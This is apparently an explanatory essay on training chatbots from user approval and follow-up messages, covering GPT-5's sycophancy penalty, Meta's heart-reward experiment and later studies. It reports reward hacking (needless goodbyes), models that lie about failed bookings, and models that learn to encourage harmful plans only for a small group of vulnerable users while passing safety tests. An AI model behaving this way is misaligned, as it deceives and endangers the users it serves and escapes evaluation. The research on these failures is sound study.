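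GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was the first big test of these promises. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), says the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. It explains that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than training. In the café example, suppose the candid answer has a sycophancy score of 0.1 and the flattering one 0.8, and a tenth of each score is subtracted as a penalty. With 40% of the weight on ratings, the candid answer would win again, by 0.63 to 0.58. The penalty counteracts flattery without requiring OpenAI to stop rewarding approval.

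OpenAI then compared GPT-5's main model with the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages that might provoke a bad response, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052. In early A/B tests, which used real conversations, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also produced the test scores. If it did, some of the gain may reflect that grader's quirks. OpenAI's discussion of sycophancy also does not specify a score that would have stopped the launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a further test, created later that year, for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

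OpenAI continued to learn from users' preferences. GPT-5 included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as which responses users preferred and when they switched models. According to the Journal report quoted by ziyunli, engineers kept relying on user signals in updates after GPT-4o because that model had been so popular, even though some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. In December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman called on the company to make "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

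OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to make ChatGPT appeal to users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after a backlash from users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to the new model, or simply preferred the old one. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, citing low use. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, officials also said in internal meetings that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. One man quoted in the report believed that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide,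 while the mother of another user alleged in a lawsuit that it had coached her son towards suicide. Data on how much people liked the model could not have shown which of these effects was more common.

Outside evaluations suggest that later models are safer, at least for people in distress. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 AI model versions. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic. The lab also found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's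 yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

There is less outside evidence about everyday flattery. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five small tests that a journalist ran on a more recent ChatGPT. The chatbot only partly agreed when told that social media had made people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" when told in a new chat that social media had made people lonelier. The journalist saw a slight shift towards the user's opinion, but a model would also give these replies if it consistently held that social media has done more harm than good.

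## Two experiments in training for users' approval

Meta has published a comparison of three versions of its chatbot, Meta AI, that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. No such comparison is available for GPT-4o. Six months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described an experiment that trained a small model for the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved of answers that would harm them.

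### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a response and choose a heart emoji. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward. The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly meant approval and correlated with lasting satisfaction.

To check the last of these, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of staying. A similar increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and one in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day.

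This link is weak support for training on hearts. People who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so training it to get more hearts may not make anyone return. The link is also tiny at realistic rates. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of responses, so a rise of 10 percentage points would be a hundred times the normal rate. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest increase that Meta achieved would improve the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%.

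### Predicting a heart

Meta trained a reward model to estimate the probability, p, that a response would get a heart. The training data consisted of a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label of 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so the team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

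The loss for each example is −log p if the response got a heart and −log(1 − p) if it didn't. If p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3 with a heart and 0.1 without one. A label of 0 usually means the user did nothing, so a helpful answer that nobody reacted to gets the same label as one that annoyed somebody.

The reward model was good at its narrow task of predicting hearts. About 85% of the time, it scored a response with a heart higher than one without. Meta also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes A/B tests had found in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

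Those other checks matter because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out such examples barely helped, so the team left the data largely unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

### Three versions in an A/B test

Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with three reward models. One predicted whether users would give an answer a heart, another predicted which answers paid annotators would find more helpful, and the third penalised unsafe answers. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

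Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Since the hearts weight was added to the other two, it made up about 9% of the total in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

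| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase for the aggressive version is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The interval for the moderate version is 0.7% to 19%, which is probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent. One person can send many prompts and may be generous with hearts throughout. If they had allowed for this, the moderate version's gain might not have been statistically significant.

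The helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests. Han and colleagues summarise the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score with no natural zero. Under the logistic formula for reward models, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56 times in 100. This loss is modest, but it does not fit the paper's claim that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

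The published results of the A/B test cover hearts but not whether people came back, which was part of the reason for choosing hearts.

### More cheerfulness and more goodbyes

Most visibly, the chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks. When a user thanked it, for example, the baseline wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a higher-scoring response wished them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Responses stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

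The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no apparent reason. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. This happened because people often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Users were probably giving the heart for a pleasant conversation that happened to end with a farewell, but the reward model could not make that distinction.

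The moderate version's lower weight made reward hacking milder but did not remove it. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version's use of "bye" almost tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the moderate version replied to a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

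The team limited the problem by trying different weights. They suggested that future work address it more directly by rewarding a high heart score only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye could then still earn a reward at the end of a conversation, but not in response to "hello".

### A loop of simulated approval

Meta gave most of the weight to helpfulness and safety, which may have helped limit the damage. Williams and colleagues studied the effects of repeatedly training a model for approval alone.

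The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations, each with a user's message and in some cases notes about the user's background. Llama replied, and a second copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. In one setting, GPT-4o-mini played the user instead because Llama's portrayal was not realistic enough.

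The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each conversation. They then collected new conversations from the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They tried this in four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described problems such as addiction or violent urges and wanted support for giving in. The model learned to encourage them. In one case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The model called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.
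- **Booking.** The model tried to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the error. They gave worse ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.
- **Advice on actions.** Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
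- **Politics.** The model was already inclined to agree with users' political opinions. After training, it strongly agreed with even the most extreme ones.

Apart from the political questions and some of the advice, the original model had behaved well almost all the time. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

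The set-up made some of these results more likely. In the advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful action had a good time and then rated the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both this and a booking tool that always fails are unrealistic.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user in these settings rewarded bad behaviour. This is especially implausible for therapy, where many people would prefer hard advice to encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that they could be led to approve of harmful answers. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

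Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training for users' approval can lead a model to target gameable users. Suppose that most users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3, while gameable users rate honest advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone honest advice gets an average rating of 7.90, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 3.12. Giving harmful encouragement only to the gameable users and honest advice to everyone else gets the highest average, 8.02.

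The gain over honest advice is only 0.12, but the training method magnified it. Each round used 160 conversations, about three of which would be with gameable users, and kept only the ten best and ten worst. With the invented ratings, any encouragement given to a gameable user would be among the ten best, and any honest advice given to one would be among the ten worst. Those three conversations could therefore account for much of what the model learned.

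This makes the harm hard to detect. If 2% of users are gameable and the model behaves badly only with them, about 980 of every 1,000 conversations will look fine. A tester whose questions show no signs of vulnerability may find no bad answers. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity and often found no change. On these tests, the model trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original model.

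The model could also identify gameable users from notes that did not describe them as gullible. In a further experiment, half the users were gameable and the only clue was a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use the original notes. It made more mistakes when the two groups had identical opening messages and it could tell them apart only by talking to them, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

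Williams and colleagues also prompted a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one example, the model wrote that a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days needed a small amount to keep his job. When the notes described the same man as open to other ways of managing stress, the model's reasoning included the danger of a relapse. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, and the researchers had used a very insistent prompt to get it.

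### Safety data and a judge

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed in standard safety data, in which people had marked which of two responses was better or safer. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

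They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another variant, they used the conversations that the judge rejected as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of these methods was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings but taught it to discourage users from making them. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but they might never notice that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip. The judge still missed this subtler behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

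In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline cases that the judge had let through. Removing bad conversations from the training data also doesn't teach the model to avoid them, as Cursor found with broken tool calls. Using the rejected conversations as bad examples should correct this, but only for those the judge can recognise.

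### Whether simulated users prove anything

All of this feedback was simulated, and the models were small even for 2024. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation does not have to represent most users, because a model can learn to target even a small minority who would sometimes reward harmful answers. They add that an experiment with real users would be expensive and, in settings such as drug addiction, possibly unethical.

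They expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

The reply is convincing about the incentive but less convincing about how easily a real service would produce the same behaviour. The simulation scored every conversation, while Meta's users gave hearts to about one response in a thousand. If 2% of users were gameable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, a million responses would yield only about 20 hearts from gameable users. A large chatbot handles enough conversations to make up for this, but its developer would probably reward other things besides approval, as Meta did.

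### What later studies found

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings, leaving out booking. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the simulated users gameable. Their method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt instead of picking the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful answer is less likely to enter training.

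In therapy talk, larger models showed a smaller gap between the harm they did to gameable users and to others (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), and some did little or no harm. In the other two settings, the gap was wider for larger models, with correlations of +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble therapy. Describing the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the one in therapy only after they also stated in the notes which users were vulnerable and removed differences in how the two groups wrote. Larger models seemed better at heeding an explicit warning, but also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

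Safety training also mattered, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in therapy talk as the smallest chat models. The study therefore confirms that models can learn to target vulnerable users under another training method, but it does not show that they always will. Its users were still simulated, and its models were much smaller than those in commercial chatbots.

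For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. The researchers used those earlier ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everyone's ratings, while the other also adapted to each individual. Each participant then compared these versions with the original model and with one given a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

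After the first response, participants chose the individually adapted version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the original 22.0%. An AI grader rated the trained versions 0.5 points more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. Their responses were also aimed more at forming a personal relationship with the user.

Participants rewarded sycophancy, but less than they rewarded substance. Among responses of similar length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale, while each extra point for being specific and tailored to the question was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher. One round of training on real approval made the model somewhat more flattering, but also changed it in more useful ways. The study did not test whether further rounds would lead to manipulation.

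Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, which bears on the objection to simulated users. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order overall and rewarded sycophancy about as much as people did. But they chose the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Such simulations may show what users reward in general, but they predict individuals' preferences poorly, and the result with 2% of users depends on how particular individuals react.

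Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the common view that sycophancy comes mainly from training on preferences. They tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

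These models learned from standard preference datasets rather than from their own users' reactions, so the result does not rule out a larger effect in a service like ChatGPT. General tests can also miss harm aimed at a few people, as they did for Williams and colleagues. But the result suggests that a company could stop using thumbs-up ratings and still have a sycophantic model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition that could explain why the effect varies. Optimising a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering. Training will make flattery more common if 40% of the highest-scoring answers are flattering, and rarer if only 10% are. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the same risk when AI judges, rather than users, provide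 the reward and their instructions treat being supportive as validating or deferring to the user.

A developer could check for this before training by scoring a sample of the current model's answers and counting how many of the highest-scoring ones are flattering. Meta's data would have failed a similar check for goodbyes. The check is less useful for behaviour that the model rarely shows before training. Eshuijs and colleagues took 100 samples from each model before training, and the amount of harm in them did not reliably predict which models would later exploit vulnerable users.

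## Learning from what users write next

Users seldom rate answers, as Meta found with its hearts, but many react to them in their next message. Researchers checked multi-turn conversations from a large public collection and found a complaint, correction, thank-you or similar reaction in about a third of them. These messages often explain what went wrong, but researchers disagree about whether training on them improves a model.

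### Five kinds of follow-up

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted the feedback in users' replies into five categories. One of the three researchers read 223 English conversations and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. The examples below are invented replies to an assistant that has wrongly called 2100 a leap year.

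| Category | Example | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "How many days will February have in 2100?" | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? Even though it ends in 00?" | 24 |
| Correction | "No, 2100 has 365 days." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

Users rarely give praise in follow-up messages because it does little for them, while a correction may get them a better answer. These messages therefore provide mostly corrective feedback, whereas users could only express approval with Meta's hearts.

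The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chats with 25 models. About two-thirds of them were too short to contain a follow-up. The researchers had a language model, Mixtral, search the rest, and it returned 173,859 examples of feedback, about 15 negative ones for every positive one.

Many of these were probably not feedback. In the conversations the researcher had labelled by hand, there were 101 cases of feedback. Mixtral marked 134 passages, but only 58 matched the researcher's labels, and it missed the other 43 cases. Some of the mismatches are debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new question.

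In a first test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. These comparisons were easy to win, because the original versions had learned only from raw text, not from examples of how to answer a user.

### Evidence that follow-ups are noisy

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applies a stricter test by asking whether a user's complaint teaches a model more than a stronger model's answer to the same request would. It uses chats from LMSYS and from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with OpenAI models that people could use for free in exchange for sharing their logs.

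The researchers first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards. These rates depend on a broad definition of feedback. For example, the paper counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because it implies that the first plot fell short, although the user may have just thought of an improvement.

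Rewarding a model for responses that users praise is risky. In the LMSYS data, the requests that led to praise were on average slightly more toxic and less well written than random ones. Many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, rewrote answers that users had complained about. It wrote one version from the original request alone and another using the old answer and the complaint as well. On LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the version based on the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request. By this measure, knowing what the user disliked did not help GPT-4o-mini write a better answer.

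The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewritten answers of each kind. As a comparison, they also trained both models on praised and criticised answers with KTO. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

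| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

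GPT-4o-mini produced the best training data for MT-Bench when given the user's complaint, but that data was the worst of its three sets for WildBench. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench after training on it than before. Vicuna and Mistral improved most on WildBench when trained on answers to random requests, which involved no feedback. Training on LMSYS gave a similar pattern, except that complaints did not help Mistral on MT-Bench.

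One possible explanation, according to Liu and colleagues, is that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows them less closely. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a report and then complain that it leaves out the costs. The training example would pair the original request with a summary that covers the costs, without including the complaint. Many such examples could teach the model to add things that users didn't ask for.

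### The reply: blame the judge

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is useful and the usual way of evaluating it is at fault. They needed answers with known errors to show this, so they took 500 difficult questions, such as maths and programming problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Gemini also wrote a short user complaint about each error.

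The researchers added 1,000 examples of feedback from real chats. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every answer twice, once with the feedback and once without. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

In real chats, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. With the inserted errors, the large model's rate rose from 86.3% to 95.6%. The small model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's text, but from 49.2% to 80.8% according to its tables.

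Vague feedback also helped. In a smaller test with inserted errors, telling the models only that their answer was wrong raised the large model's rate to 89.7% and the small one's to 59.5%. A thumbs-down gives a model about as much information, so it could also help a model find its mistake.

The researchers next had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions directly, without seeing the feedback. In real chats, it picked the revision written without feedback more often, by 55% to 33% for the large model and 52% to 35% for the small one, and called the rest ties. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result.

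The decisive cases are those in which only the revision written with feedback fixed the problem, so the judge should always choose that revision. In real chats, it did so in only 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one. When errors were inserted, it did so in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

The judge could recognise the inserted errors when nothing else had changed, choosing o3's original answer over the faulty copy at least 96% of the time. It did worse with revisions, which also differed in other ways. Models working without feedback made more changes to tone, length and layout, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge favoured these changes over a correction.

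### How well the reply holds up

The argument is strong for the inserted errors, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. They also compared the automatic check with human annotators' verdicts on 94 samples. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

On 63 samples from real chats, kappa was only 0.24. The same check decided which cases counted as decisive, so the figures of 34% and 54% are unreliable. If the check wrongly recorded that a revision without feedback had failed, the judge may have had good reason to prefer that revision. There are no human verdicts to settle this because annotators found the long answers too difficult to compare.

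The check also measures whether a revision did what the user asked, which gives an advantage to a model that has read the request. Suppose a user insists that 2100 is a leap year. A revision that agrees has addressed the feedback, so the check may count it as a success and mark a judge wrong for choosing the correct answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that following real feedback does not guarantee a better answer and call their check an approximation.

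They also left out much of the feedback that Liu and colleagues used. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The model should change that user's recipe without learning to give everyone a vegan one. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each piece of real feedback would improve the answer for other people asking the same question, and kept only the 47.9% that passed. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 86% of them.

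The reply also does not include any training. It says its findings should carry over to training, but bias in the judge does not easily explain Liu and colleagues' training results. GPT-4 graded both of their benchmarks, and training on answers based on complaints produced some of the highest scores on one and low scores on the other. The two papers are compatible if follow-ups help repair the conversation they appear in but many of them are bad examples for answering other users.

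### Training on the difference a follow-up makes

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on users' follow-ups without writing new answers or predicting ratings. A model can often correct itself after reading a user's complaint, so the method trains it to respond from the start as it would after reading the complaint.

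After the user has replied, the trainers go back over the model's answer and calculate the probability of each token twice. The first time, the model sees only what it saw when it wrote the answer. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The training signal for token i is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the token, y_<i is the part of the answer before it, and o is the user's next message. A_i is positive if o raises the token's probability and negative if o lowers it.

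In an example from the paper, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the first three tokens might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

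The trainers put these numbers into the same policy gradient formula that Cursor used for Tab, with A_i in place of the reward. Training makes the comma after "YES" much less probable, so stopping there becomes more probable, even though the user never wrote out the right answer. The probability of "YES" hardly changes because the user didn't object to it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply, including "YES".

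This is called self-distillation because the model with the complaint in its context acts as a teacher for the same model without it. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 work in much the same way.

A next message unrelated to the answer should change the token probabilities very little. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks "What is 27*4?", and the signal is close to zero for every token. Trainers can therefore include conversations without first identifying which messages are feedback, a task Mixtral had done poorly.

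### Results on real and simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved on every main benchmark. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the general quality of answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. It also rose from 14.0 to 15.5 on difficult maths and coding questions, and from 62.5 to 63.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

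These gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved only slightly.

The choice of conversations mattered too. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points, and maths and coding fell by 0.6. The gains did not come from copying the answers in the logs, which older OpenAI models had written. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

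The method can also adapt a model to one person, where the goal is to learn personal preferences. The researchers simulated a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge acting as that user preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The researchers told the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so the test could not show whether the answers became less accurate as they became more agreeable.

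In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email and then asks for it to be rewritten in a formal tone. The second request gives words such as "Hey" and "Quick" strongly negative signals. The researchers expect the model to write more formally when this user next needs a work email. The same change would be a mistake in a model that everyone shares, because people who prefer a friendly email might get a formal one too.

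False corrections are another danger. When a user insists that 2100 is a leap year, a model that would stand by the correct answer learns little, because its probabilities barely change. But a sycophantic model that would give in becomes more likely, after training, to give the next user the false answer without any pressure. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Most of their benchmark gains come from a single round of training on old logs. Repeated rounds, as in the nightly training described in the next section, could compound such errors.

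### Limiting a correction to the tasks it fits

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to keep personal wishes from becoming general rules. Their system, SLIFT, first has the untrained model split each follow-up into separate points. It then compares each point with the original request and gives it one of three labels:

- **Fix:** every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy the point. A factual correction belongs here, as does a reminder of a length limit that the user had already set.
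- **Spec:** the point is compatible with the request, but a valid answer could ignore it. In the paper's example, the user would like an analogy drawn from the kitchen.
- **Null:** the point gives no reliable guidance on the original request, perhaps because it is unclear or asks for something new, such as a poem.

Under the instructions for this step, a point does not become a requirement just because a user made it later. The original request did not mention diet, so the vegan recipe would be a Spec. In the real chats that Li and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B labelled only 19% of the points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null.

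SLIFT uses Fix and Spec points to train two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. One adapter, the Generalist, is trained on Fix points with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. These corrections change how the model answers all users.

The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from Spec points. It reads a new request and the Generalist's draft, then either leaves the draft alone or suggests a change, which the Generalist makes. Its training examples include a suggestion only if something in the request or the draft supports it. For example, a suggestion to leave the cheese out of a pasta recipe could be included if the user mentioned a vegan guest, but not if they asked only for the recipe. In one test, a user asked for an email seeking a manager's feedback on a dashboard. The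 Specialist suggested a shorter opening and two bullet points so that a busy manager could read the email quickly.

The researchers trained two models on 15,000 examples of feedback from real chats. They also retrained both with Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which uses the whole follow-up:

| Model and test | Untrained | Whole follow-up | SLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, IFEval | 82.6 | 79.8 | 86.4 |
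| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 62.3 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| Ministral 3 14B, IFEval | 65.9 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 63.8 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B, MMLU-Pro | 52.3 | 50.5 | 52.2 |

SLIFT improved instruction-following and general quality with almost no loss of knowledge. Training on whole follow-ups made both models worse on every test, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had reported gains for Qwen3-8B. The two groups selected different chats and scored IFEval differently. Li and colleagues also trained an adapter with settings chosen to match their other comparisons, and they had an interest in their own method doing better. An independent group would need to run both methods on the same data to find out whether training on whole follow-ups usually helps or harms.

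Further tests on Ministral support keeping the two kinds of correction apart. Training the Generalist on both Fix and Spec points lowered the IFEval score from 69.7 to 67.6, still above the untrained model's. Removing the examples that taught the Specialist to leave a draft alone lowered the score to 57.6, well below the untrained model's. The full system changed only about one answer in eight on IFEval and none on MMLU-Pro.

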